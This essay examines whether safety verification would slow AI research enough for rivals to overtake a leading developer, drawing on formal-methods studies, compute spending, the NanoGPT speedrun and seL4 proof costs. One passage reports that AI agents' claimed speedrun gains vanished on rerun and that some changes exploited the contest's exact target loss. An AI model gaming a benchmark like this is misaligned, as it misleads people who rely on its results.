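In *Trade-offs between Productivity and Quality in Selecting Software Development Practices* (2003), MacCormack, Kemerer and colleagues surveyed the managers of 29 projects at Hewlett-Packard and its spin-off Agilent. The median project had nine people, lasted 14 months and produced 70,000 new lines of code. On average, the requirements specification was only 55% complete when coding began.

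Showing customers a prototype early was the only practice associated with both higher productivity and fewer defects. In the researchers' statistical model, an application project whose first prototype has 40% of the final functions produces 18.1 lines of code per person per day. With 20% of the functions in the first prototype, productivity rises 46% to 26.5 lines (the article's figure of 35% does not match its own numbers), and customers report 27% fewer defects. Rebuilding the whole system every day was associated with higher productivity but not with a significant difference in defects. Design reviews, and tests run whenever a programmer added code, were associated with fewer defects. Neither was associated with significantly lower productivity, though a sample this small could easily fail to reveal a difference.

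Projects with more complete requirements at the start were also more productive, but this association no longer held once the statistical model controlled for early prototypes and daily builds. MacCormack and colleagues think customers' reactions to a prototype can supply the information a full specification would otherwise provide.

Unlike the student experiments, these are real projects, but nobody assigned the practices at random. A team may have a prototype ready early because it is strong or its job is easy. The final models' degrees of freedom imply samples of only 20 projects for defects and 19 for productivity, and the researchers picked the predictors from a longer list, which makes chance findings more likely.

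Other evidence supports early specification. Kwan and Berry reproduce figures for 25 NASA projects. Cost overruns ran as high as 165% where the initial study took about 4% of development cost, and as low as 20% where it took 23%. More study may have prevented mistakes or just produced more realistic budgets. Kwan and Berry also describe a drawing program whose developer spent nearly five months on requirements instead of the planned two. She still finished on time, because implementation and testing took 3.4 months instead of six. However, her customer knew what he wanted, partly because he had already used prototypes by earlier students.

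### Trials of formal methods

Formal methods express a specification in mathematical notation, which makes proof possible, though a team can use the notation without proving anything. In 1994, Fenton and colleagues found little or no published evidence for the claims made about formal methods. IBM and Oxford University had reported that using a formal notation called Z cut the cost of a large product by 9%, but the published results did not include the figures needed to check this.

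British Aerospace ran one of the few direct comparisons. Two teams specified a gateway that decides whether messages travel over a secure or an insecure line, and one of them also wrote at least the security functions in a formal notation. According to Kwan and Berry, this took about 25% more effort. The formal team asked the customer about 60 questions and the conventional team about 40, and a larger share of the formal team's questions concerned data and exceptional conditions. The company expected quicker and cleaner implementation to make up for the extra effort, but Kwan and Berry knew of no follow-up that reported whether it did.

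In 2002, Sobel and Clarkson published a comparison of undergraduate teams that had each written a lift simulation. All six teams trained in formal methods produced programs that passed every test, while only five of the eleven other teams did. Sobel and Clarkson concluded that formal analysis had made the programs more correct.

Berry and Tichy (2003), in *Comments on "Formal Methods Application"*, disputed this conclusion. The students in the formal group had volunteered for a harder curriculum, so they may already have been more able or more motivated. They had also received more teaching. In a later exam on analytical problems in computer science, they answered 36% more questions correctly than the average student in their year, and Berry and Tichy doubted that formal methods alone could explain this. Nobody recorded how the other teams had worked, and some may have started coding with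 no design at all. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but it was based on only six tests and might have disappeared if other tests had been used.

Sobel and Clarkson defended their experiment as valid in *Response to "Comments on 'Formal methods application'"* (2003). They wrote that many of the supposed faults came from misunderstandings and that others were inherent in an educational experiment. A university may be unable to force students into a course, but that doesn't rule out the other explanations for the result. For the question of overtaking, the most serious omission is that nobody measured how long the teams took, so the formal teams could have needed an extra afternoon or three times as long.

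Pfleeger and Hatton (1997), in *Investigating the influence of formal methods*, studied an air-traffic information system of about 200,000 lines that professionals had built for the UK Civil Aviation Authority. Different groups had built different parts, some with formal notations and one, the user interface, without. During development, the formal parts needed 19.6 changes per thousand lines and the informal part 21.0, hardly a difference. After delivery, the formal parts needed 0.12 changes per module and the informal part 0.27. Pfleeger and Hatton found no compelling evidence that formal design alone had produced better code, but they thought it had yielded highly reliable code in combination with other techniques.

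Caution was justified because the parts of the system did different jobs. Users of a new system often ask for changes to its screens, and they would have done so however the programmers had designed them. Only the group working on the local network used any proofs. Its fault reports peaked earlier than those of the other groups, so proof may have revealed errors sooner.

Engineers on a British naval system for helicopter landings recorded how many faults proof and testing each found. According to Kwan and Berry, proofs about the specification took 2.5% of the project's effort and found 16% of the faults. Proofs about the code took 4.5% and found about 5%, while testing individual units of code took 25% and found about 16%. Both kinds of proof found more faults for the effort than unit testing did, but all of these engineers had experience with formal methods and code proofs, and checks that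 run early can find the easy faults before later checks do. Tests of the complete system found more faults than either kind of proof, mostly mistakes in the requirements.

The studies of formal methods mostly counted faults, which is a poor measure of danger. Fenton and colleagues cite data from nine large IBM products in which a third of the faults would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of use on average, and only about 2% would each cause one more than once in 50 years. A method that finds many faults but misses that 2% does little for reliability.

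The best evidence that care need not slow a team comes from Cleanroom, a method in which programmers check their code by reading and reasoning about it, and separate testers run it. NASA's baseline was six errors per thousand lines of code and 24 lines a day. With Cleanroom, its staff had 4.5 errors per thousand lines and wrote 40 lines a day, while contractors on a larger project had 3.2 errors and wrote 26 lines. Fenton and colleagues judge that this NASA study meets nearly all of their criteria. The projects differed, so the gain in speed may have other causes, but there is no sign of a large loss of speed. The programmers gave up much of their own experimenting, but it was for debugging rather than research.

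### What carries over to AI research

The students in the 1982 experiment had the formulas for their program in a book. Only 5% to 7% of the code they wrote performed the calculations. About 70% was for the user interface, where a prototype is especially helpful because people can try it. AI researchers often don't know whether an idea will work at all, so they have more to learn from each attempt. If prototypes help most when a team is uncertain, their advantage could exceed 1.8 in research, even though 1.8 is generous for the original experiment. *The Efficacy of Prototyping Under Time Constraints* (Dow, Heddleston and Klemmer, 2009) gives some support for this from a design task with tight time limits. Participants who could try several versions did better than those who could not, and newcomers who iterated did as well as people who had done the task before but could not iterate.

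Prototyped AI systems are probably less robust too, because a demonstration shows what a system does but not how it fails under rare conditions. That is a reason to check a system before its failures matter, but it doesn't show whether the check should be a proof, a review or a test.

The figures for specification effort are harder to apply to AI research. The student teams had to specify their entire product, while a safety demand may cover only one property. The 25% at British Aerospace is closer to that case, because the team could use the notation for the security functions alone. But that figure covers a specification and not a proof, and neither it nor the factor of 1.8 is an upper limit on the work a proof takes. Completed proofs, such as the one for the seL4 operating-system kernel, are a better guide to that. All of these figures count people's hours, whereas an AI team may spend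 much of its time waiting for computers and could write specifications while it waits.

Short trials can make an unfamiliar method look worse than it is. When NASA programmers moved from Fortran to Ada, their first projects were less productive and of lower quality, but by the third project Ada was ahead. A developer newly required to specify its systems might look slow for a year or more before anyone could judge the method fairly.

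In all of these studies, people wrote the code by hand. Prototyping takes much less work when an AI system writes the code, but the system may also draft the specification and the proof, so the ratio could rise or fall. Berry and Tichy recommended teaching every participant formal methods, randomly assigning them to a formal or informal task just before the work began, using a large set of automatically generated tests, and recording the time spent. This design would suit a trial of AI-assisted development, which would also have to give both groups the same AI system.

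Even a developer that slows down a lot takes time to lose its lead. Suppose two developers advance at the same pace, one six months ahead of the other, until a new requirement slows all of the leader's research by a factor of 1.8. The rival then gains about 0.45 months every month and catches up after roughly 13 months. If the requirement instead adds 25% to the effort, the rival gains 0.2 months every month and catches up after 30 months. Both figures assume that the requirement applies to everything the leader does, so a requirement that applied to only some of its experiments would let the leader stay ahead for longer.

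## How much AI research gains from fast experiments

An AI experiment is a cycle in which a researcher has an idea, writes code to try it, runs the code and analyses the result, which often suggests the next idea. The first premise of the claim about overtaking is that AI advances mainly through fast experiments. Whether this is true depends on how much progress these cycles bring.

The four steps take very different amounts of time. In July 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, published interviews with two leading participants in a public contest to train a small language model quickly. They had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One estimate was about 20 hours of tinkering before a successful idea showed any sign of working. Once an idea worked, the rest usually went quickly. One late record took ten minutes, though the contributor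 called it unrepresentative. Fast runs help with the slow part, which was finding out which ideas were wrong.

### Where the computing power goes

Large developers also spend heavily on computing power, or compute, and most of their research spending goes to exploration. Epoch AI, an organisation that collects data on the AI industry, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that 9.6% of this went to the final training runs that produced the released models. The rest went to trial runs at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and other development work.

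The estimate is rough. The total comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a projection for the last quarter, and Epoch AI had to assume how many years OpenAI had spread its research costs over. But the conclusion would hold even if the errors were fairly large. The most expensive final run was probably GPT-4.5's, which Epoch AI assumes used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips (Nvidia processors for AI) for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The highest figures give a cost of about $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of the total.

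Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies. They estimate that MiniMax spent 22.6% of its $141 million of research compute on final runs, and Z.ai 12.3% of its $216 million. The remainder paid for large trial runs and producing data as well as fast experiments. These figures measure money rather than calculations performed, and experiments leave more chips idle than final runs do because researchers have to wait between runs and debug failed jobs.

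Requiring safety verification before each final training run would leave most of a developer's research compute free for other work, whereas requiring it before each experiment would affect much of the 90% that isn't used for final runs. OpenAI's spending on research compute is also growing, and Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for 2025.

Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier can skip much of this exploration by learning from the leaders what works. It can read their papers, study how their models behave or train on their models' output. They would therefore expect such a company to spend a larger share of its compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to settle it. If the prediction is right, copying reduces the compute needed to catch up but not to overtake, because a rival that catches up has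 nobody left to copy and must find out for itself which experiments fail.

### What short runs have added up to

The contest in METR's interviews is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which participants train a language model with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on eight H100 chips. The record goes to the run that takes the least time to reach a fixed validation loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

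In May 2024 this took 45 minutes. By April 2026, after 82 records, participants could do it 33 times as fast, in less than a minute and a half. That is an average compounded gain of just over 4% per record. The gains have since become smaller. djdumpling (2026) and two classmates at Yale ran dozens of failed experiments before taking 0.6 seconds off the record in May, bringing it to 81.2 seconds. Wang (2026) reports in a post a time of 77.34 seconds in June.

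METR estimates that the 82 records took about 1,650 hours of work, less than one person's working year. This figure is unreliable because METR asked an AI model to guess the hours from the submitted code, then scaled up its guesses to match what the two interviewed contributors remembered about six records. The estimate also leaves out work by participants who never set a record and by researchers elsewhere whose published methods the participants borrowed.

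Much of the speed-up came from borrowed ideas. In an earlier analysis of the first 77 records, METR (2026) found that ideas imported from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3.0 times and ideas invented in the contest 1.6 times. Multiplied together, these factors roughly equal the total speed-up at that date, which was 31 times. Relatively simple changes together made training about 21 times as fast. One of them, a switch to a newly released library, made it 30% faster.

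Since January 2025, participants have had fewer existing techniques left to borrow and have invented more of their own. The average record since then has raised speed by a little over 1%, and no single contribution has raised it by more than 8%. METR found that each 1% gain took a fairly constant amount of labour, around 16 hours. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. If METR's estimate is right, this uneven pace reflects changes in how many hours people worked.

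Some of these gains have held at larger scale. Muon, a method of adjusting a model's parameters that participants invented for the third record, was later used to train the much larger models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, used many improvements from the speedrun in nanochat, his software for training small chat models. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he reported matching GPT-2 for about $73, compared with about $43,000 for OpenAI's original training run in 2019. Better chips account for part of that saving. METR cautions that what helps a model with 124 million parameters may not matter for one with more than 100 billion.

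In March 2026, Karpathy had an AI agent run the whole experiment cycle, in a system he called autoresearch. The agent reads the training code, chooses a change, makes it and trains a small model, typically for five minutes on one chip. It keeps the change if the validation loss falls and undoes it otherwise. VentureBeat reports that one overnight run of 126 experiments lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697.

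In a longer, two-day session, the agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. Karpathy then applied the 20 to a larger model, where they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The larger model was "still fairly small" (Fortune, 2026), so the test covered only one modest step up in size, although VentureBeat describes the changes as transferring perfectly to larger models.

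Settings chosen on a small model can also be wrong for a larger one. A copy of nanochat's documentation on Mintlify gives the example of batch size, the amount of text a model processes between adjustments. The developers had tuned it on a 12-layer model. A 26-layer model needed larger batches, and training took 5% less time with the batch size doubled.

Safety checks on every trial could have slowed Autoresearch a lot or only slightly, depending on how long each check took. About 97% of the agent's 700 trials produced nothing worth keeping. If each trial had needed two working days of proof, like the networks in the warehouse example, the proofs would have taken 1,400 working days for an 11% gain. An automatic 30-second safety test would have made each five-minute trial only 10% longer.

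### Gains that depend on scale

Counting successful small experiments may exaggerate their importance, because some of the most valuable ideas show their full value only in large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, they removed well-known improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed.

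Most of the improvements each saved less than a factor of two. All the improvements together saved a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate savings predicts 21.7. The improvements overlapped, so testing one change at a time overstated the combined gain.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared two network designs, the LSTM and the transformer, at several sizes. The LSTM was the usual choice for language before 2017, and the transformer is the basis of today's language models. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

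Extended to the compute levels of 2023, these trends could account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. If each doubling of efficiency counts equally, two changes provided 88% of that gain: the switch to transformers, and a better division of compute between making the model larger and training it on more text.

This is a very long extrapolation. The largest model tested had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the trend would greatly change the result. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which has since become more important. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests another reason for the pattern. Researchers may have found methods that help at large scale because their employers kept buying more chips and they wanted ways to use them. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have found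 other methods.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, slowing down small experiments delays progress less than one would expect from the number of lost trials, because most of those trials were looking for small gains. But researchers also found the large gains by experiment, and could not know beforehand which experiments would produce them. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a change that depends on scale can look modest in a small test, so researchers may need a lot of compute to recognise its value. Requiring safety verification before large training runs would then delay some of the most informative experiments. The transformer itself was probably easier to recognise, since Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation already gives it a 77-fold advantage at the compute levels of 2017.

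### The limit on faster cycles

AI tools now write much of the code in AI research, which speeds up one step of the cycle. Suppose a cycle takes ten days, five for coding and five for everything else, and a new tool makes coding ten times faster. Coding now takes half a day, so the whole cycle takes 5.5 days, and researchers complete about 1.8 times as many cycles as before (10/5.5). Even if coding took no time at all, a cycle would still take five days, so the speed-up could never exceed 2. In general, if a step takes up a share *s* of the cycle and becomes *k* times faster, the whole cycle becomes faster by a factor of

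1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

The result has nothing to do with the similar factor of 1.8 from the 1984 prototyping experiment, which compared hours of labour.

The formula is also useful for testing large claims. A whole cycle can become four times faster only if tools speed up steps that take at least 75% of its time, and at exactly 75% those steps would have to take no time. If coding takes half the cycle, a tool that only writes code cannot produce a fourfold speedup.

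As the other steps in a research cycle get faster, a safety check of fixed length adds proportionally more time. A two-day check lengthens the ten-day cycle by 20% and the 5.5-day cycle by 36%. If AI tools speed up research but not verification, the same safety requirement will burden developers more every year.

Teams can avoid some of the waiting by running several experiments at once. When METR let AI agents do this in the speedrun, those agents went through their budget for AI use roughly twice as fast as agents with one set of chips. But a team can work ahead only on ideas that don't depend on the result it is waiting for. If each experiment builds on the last, a delay to one delays all the later ones.

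### Whether labour can replace compute

The cycle example assumes that faster coding cannot make up for slow runs. But a team with more time to think might choose its experiments better and need fewer of them. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, plenty of labour can largely make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, the shortage of compute eventually limits progress however much labour is added.

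The table shows how much difference this makes if labour and compute are equally important at the start and a developer then gets ten times as much labour but no more compute.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times |

The result in the second row is the same as in the coding example, because the steps of a cycle that must happen in order are inputs that substitute poorly for one another.

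Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Wages rose relative to the price of compute over this period, and Whitfill and Wu looked at how much the companies responded by using more compute per employee.

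The first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means labour can replace compute quite easily. The second gave −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour cannot replace compute at all.

The first model measures compute as the total available for research, while the second measures it as the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest AI models that the company could run with that total. As AI models grow, each such experiment needs more chips, so a company can own far more compute than before and still be unable to run more of them. Which model is right depends on how much researchers can learn from small runs, and the work of Gundlach and colleagues gives some reason to worry about relying on those.

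The data cannot settle the question, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed that it was always one third of training compute. In their second model, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI's figures for 2024 imply a much higher ratio, with about nine times as much spending on other research compute as on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimated elasticity if the true ratio stayed constant, but it would if the true ratio changed over the decade.

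In another paper, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier results inconclusive. They suggest giving randomly chosen teams more researchers or more compute and comparing their progress. Since that would be expensive, they also propose asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The two speedrun participants whom METR interviewed were sure that compute had not limited their work. "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," one said. Each had spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, and contestants often worked on a single chip until the final experiments. But their model takes less than two minutes to train. Researchers at a frontier developer may have to wait days for a result or compete with colleagues for chips, so the two interviews are poor evidence about what limits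 frontier research.

For METR's AI agents in the same contest, by contrast, experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR acknowledges that the agents, which had 32 chips available continuously, probably used them wastefully. Even so, when ideas cost less to produce, testing them takes up a larger share of the cost of research.

How much a safety requirement slows research also depends on whether the bottleneck is compute or ideas. Researchers who mostly wait for chips can write specifications and proofs in the meantime and lose little research time, but if ideas are scarce, that work takes time away from finding new ones. A safety requirement that stops runs without giving researchers extra work slows research most when compute is scarce, because the chips sit idle unless the developer has other experiments to run on them.

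### More code and more progress

Cunningham and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that its engineers added about eight times as many lines of code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If coding took half the time in a research cycle and really became eight times faster, the whole cycle would be only about 1.8 times faster. Lines of code may also overstate the gain in coding itself, because AI tools can write a long program where a person would have written a short one.

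Self-assessments are lower. Anthropic's staff estimated that its Claude models made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey put the effect of AI at 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also cite a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues that measured experienced programmers' productivity and found that AI tools reduced it.

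OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. That suggests the company finds the tools valuable, but the figure doesn't measure what the research produced.

Cunningham and colleagues try to connect productivity to progress by asking when AI research would speed itself up without more people or chips. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have each roughly tripled every year, so they assume that 1% more effort brings 1% more efficiency. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. For the process to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by more than 1%, which is about 15% per full point.

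Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point raised their productivity by about 9% (1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4). If their productivity doubled, each point raised it by about 4%. Both figures are below the 15% threshold, so on this rough calculation AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the figure has been rising and don't rule out that it will pass 15% soon.

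Whether AI progress accelerates by itself affects how much a developer loses by pausing. If progress is steady, a developer that pauses for a month loses about a month's progress, whenever it pauses. If progress accelerated, each month would bring more than the one before, so a developer would fall further behind in ability the later it took a month's pause.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing software run faster, and less with designing new kinds of network. Some of the easier gains are limited. If a program already uses half of a chip's maximum speed, tuning can at most double its speed. Research could then speed up for a while and slow down again once the remaining problems were ones that AI helped with less.

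*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (Prime Intellect, 2026) reports that AI agents made about 10,000 runs on a separate track of the speedrun in May 2026. They used about 14,000 chip-hours and cut the number of training steps from 2,990 to 2,930, or 2%. The agents beat the human record in every session, so the advance is real, but the number of runs gave no indication of its size.

AI systems may also be getting better at choosing what to try. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Better choices would shorten the part of the cycle that the speedrun participants found slowest. But Anthropic was testing its own model, and only four of the 18 people it surveyed thought the model could replace a junior researcher after three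 months of work on the software around it.

### False gains and replication

Fast experiments can also produce gains that aren't real. In *Winner's Curse?* (2018), Sculley, Snoek, Rahimi and Wiltschko argued that standards of evidence in machine learning had not kept up with the field's pace, and gave examples where this had slowed progress.

The danger grows with the number of trials. Suppose an agent tries 700 changes that all do nothing, and random variation makes 2% of them look like improvements. The agent will keep 14 changes and report a success. Karpathy's agent kept about 20 out of 700, so that count alone would not show that the improvements were real. The 11% gain on the larger model is much better evidence. Even so, adlrocha's *Auto-research* reports that some gains from one session did not appear in the next, and that Karpathy called them fragile. The newsletter also raises the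 problem of judging hundreds of experiments on the same validation text, since the agent may keep changes that suit that text in particular.

METR let six AI models try to improve a speedrun record, spending up to $10,000 on a run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their final programs. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made real gains of about 1.5% and 1%. The contest's maintainer thought only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's were worth adopting. Some of the rejected changes exploited the contest's exact target loss, for example by freezing part of the model when its loss had almost reached the target.

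One reply is that other researchers will soon find such mistakes if they can easily repeat the work. The statistician David Donoho has argued that parts of data science advance so quickly because people share their data and code and compete on common problems, a combination he calls frictionless reproducibility. In such a field, a false gain should not last long, because the next person to build on it will notice it doesn't work.

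The speedrun comes close to this ideal. Every record includes its code, and runs are so short that METR could repeat each claimed improvement at least 40 times (at 90 seconds each, 40 runs take an hour). *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* uses 19 of the records to test whether AI agents can reproduce earlier improvements.

But repeating an experiment doesn't reveal a mistake in code that everybody copies. For months, one setting in the speedrun's program had no effect, and no human participant noticed before an AI system called Station found the error. Repetition also becomes expensive at the scale where developers most need it. METR notes that it may take millions of dollars' worth of compute to test whether a new training method helps a frontier model. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment at all if the developer keeps its code secret.

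Safety evaluations can go wrong in the same way when a developer runs them inside a fast cycle. If an agent produced 700 unsafe versions of a model and a safety test wrongly passed 2% of them, 14 would pass, and the developer might then choose the best performer among them. Testing the chosen version again on fresh cases would catch it 98% of the time, provided the two tests don't tend to miss the same problems. That takes one extra test per release instead of a proof for every experiment.

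## What formal proof has cost in software projects

Researchers at NICTA, an Australian research institute, and the University of New South Wales published unusually detailed records of the effort it took to prove a piece of software correct. The software, seL4, is an operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. A bug in a kernel can damage anything else on the machine, so the team made seL4 a microkernel, a kernel kept as small as possible. When they finished the first proof in July 2009, seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the team's research group.

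### What the seL4 team proved

The team's main proof was of functional correctness, meaning that the C code can do only what its specification allows. The specification describes how the kernel must respond to every request, including faulty ones. The team wrote the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step, but people have to supply most of the ideas.

If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never writes past the end of a block of memory, an error that attackers often exploit to take over a program. It also never leaks memory, as Klein explains in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*. The proof doesn't show that the kernel is secure in general, because that would first require a definition of security. The team later defined two security properties: programs cannot change data without permission, and they cannot read or infer it without permission. Proving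 both took another 4.1 person-years.

The first proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware all worked correctly. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that two more person-years of work removed the assumption about the compiler. The proofs also don't cover timing, so a program might still obtain a secret by timing the kernel's responses, as Klein, Andronick and colleagues acknowledge in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*. Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014), in *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels*, add the assumption that the formal properties describe what people want from the system.

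The proof of the C code revealed 144 bugs. Earlier, student projects and work on a version for another processor had turned up only 16. Most of the 144 were typing mistakes, misreadings of the specification, or code that somebody had forgotten to update. A serious testing campaign would probably have caught more than 16.

### The labour behind the proof

Building the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took 20.5. Of the 20.5, about 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse, half a person-year into writing the specifications, and 11 into the proofs.

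Other researchers often cite 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for about 8,500 lines of code. Gernot Heiser, a member of the team, calls this "quite incorrect" in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on his blog, microkerneldude. A computer generated some of those lines, and people wrote 165,000. The 20 person-years include reusable libraries, and verifying the kernel itself took 11. The group's own page may have added to the confusion by describing all 200,000 lines as manually written. That page and Klein both give a total of about 25 person-years for the whole project. Klein's total includes exploratory work and models that the team later discarded.

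Because the next team would not have to build the tools again, Klein and colleagues estimate that a similar kernel would take 8 person-years, including 6 for the proof. The group's page gives a total of under 10. Both forecasts come from the people who know the tools best, and a team new to them would need longer.

How much more effort a proved kernel seems to take depends on what it is compared with. SLOCCount, a program that estimates development effort from code size, gives 4 person-years for a kernel like seL4 without proof. Another research group spent about 6 person-years on Pistachio, an earlier, unproved kernel of the same family. The table shows three estimates of the effort needed for a proved kernel, each divided by these two figures and by the 2.2 person-years the seL4 team spent building the kernel, excluding proof.

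| Cost of the proved kernel | Against the 2.2 spent on building | Against SLOCCount's 4 | Against Pistachio's 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole project, 22.7 person-years | 10.3 times | 5.7 times | 3.8 times |
| Without the reusable tools, 13.7 | 6.2 times | 3.4 times | 2.3 times |
| Estimated repeat, 8 | 3.6 times | 2.0 times | 1.3 times |

Klein and colleagues use the estimate of 4 and conclude that a repeat would cost about twice as much as ordinary development. The first column is more relevant to overtaking, because a rival could build its kernel in the same way and skip the proof. The developer in the earlier example has a six-month lead over a rival that advances at the same pace. If proof multiplied the labour behind all the developer's work by 3.6, and the developer hired nobody, the rival would catch up after about eight months.

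These ratios don't carry over to larger programs. Heiser cites research by Matichuk and others which found that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the formal specification, so doubling the specification would make the proof four times as long. Engineers can shorten the proof by dividing a system into independent parts. With ten equal parts, each proof is a hundredth as long as a single proof of the whole system, so all ten together are a tenth as long, not counting the proof that the parts fit together. Heiser doubts that seL4 could be divided this way, because almost everything in it is connected to everything else.

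### The price per line

At the labour rates Klein and colleagues use, the whole seL4 project cost $362 per line of code, and repeating it would cost $127. SLOCCount's estimate of 4 person-years works out at about $64 per line. An industry rule of thumb is $1,000 per line for software certified at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard, although that level requires weaker evidence than the seL4 proof provides.

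Proved software therefore appears to cost more than ordinary software and less than certified software, though the comparison with certified software is rough. In *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), Heiser traces a similar figure of about $1,000 to an estimate that the software company Green Hills made some ten years earlier for one of its own products. That estimate also covered design, testing and certification fees. The price of the proof is uncertain too. Klein had earlier put it at about $700 per line for 25 person-years. This is nearly twice the later figure for only slightly more labour, so most of the difference must come from the price he assigned to a person-year.

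The savings of formal proof over certification matter only to a company that would otherwise have to certify its product, such as an aircraft manufacturer. AI researchers mostly write software that nobody certifies, so a proof would be an added cost for them.

### Redoing the proof after a change

A proof applies to one version of a program. After every change to seL4, a computer rechecks the proofs and identifies the parts that no longer hold, which people then have to repair. Klein and colleagues could not give a general formula for how much work these repairs take, but they describe several cases.

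| Change to the kernel | Work to make the change | Work to redo the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About 1 day | 2 to 3 days |
| New request that combines existing ones | 1 day | Less than a quarter of a person-month |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | Not recorded; under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

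The last two rows show that the amount of changed code is a poor guide to the proof effort. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces changed 12% of the existing prototype code and added another 37%. The single-use permissions affected less than 5% of the code, but redoing the proof took 17% of the original proof effort. The kernel had previously created and deleted permissions only under carefully controlled conditions, but now it did so whenever a message arrived. This broke several of the proof's invariants, which are properties that must remain true after every operation, and the team had to prove their replacements for the whole kernel.

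A developer who made one small change a day would keep two or three people busy redoing proofs. A company could afford that for an important component. But a team that made one change a month as disruptive as the single-use permissions would need about 12 people working on proofs all year. Much AI research consists of changes that could disrupt a proof that much, such as replacing one network design with another. However, Klein and colleagues point out that a proved kernel no longer needs bug fixes in its code, which are otherwise among the most frequent changes.

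The seL4 developers usually tried out a change in an experimental copy of the kernel, and put it into the main version only after discussing the re-proving work with the verification team. Ideas that failed in the experimental copy never needed a proof, and verification could not delay the experiments because it came after them.

A proof can also stay the same while the software around it changes. Boeing used the seL4 kernel in the computer of an experimental unmanned helicopter to separate critical flight software from ordinary Linux programs. Professional attackers who had succeeded against earlier versions of the test vehicles got full control of the Linux part but could not break out of it. Engineers could replace the Linux programs every day without changing the kernel's proof.

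An AI developer could put a frequently retrained model behind the same kind of boundary, which would limit the files and networks the model could reach. The boundary would not stop the model from giving a user harmful advice through a permitted channel, and people would still have to judge whether the list of permissions is sensible.

### Experimenting first

The team started with a prototype in Haskell rather than a complete specification. Haskell is a programming language close enough to mathematics that a tool could translate the prototype into Isabelle/HOL automatically. The developers also connected the prototype to a simulated computer and ran real programs on it, so they could try out a design long before the kernel was finished.

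Meanwhile, the verification team wrote the specification and began proving that the prototype's design met it. This work led to about 300 changes to the specification and 200 to the prototype. About half of these changes corrected bugs, and the rest made the proof easier.

Once the design had settled, the developers rewrote the kernel in C by hand. The first version took three weeks. The rewrite was necessary because a Haskell program needs supporting code that is much bigger than the kernel and would have been hard to verify. People were using the C version in student projects before the proof about the C code began.

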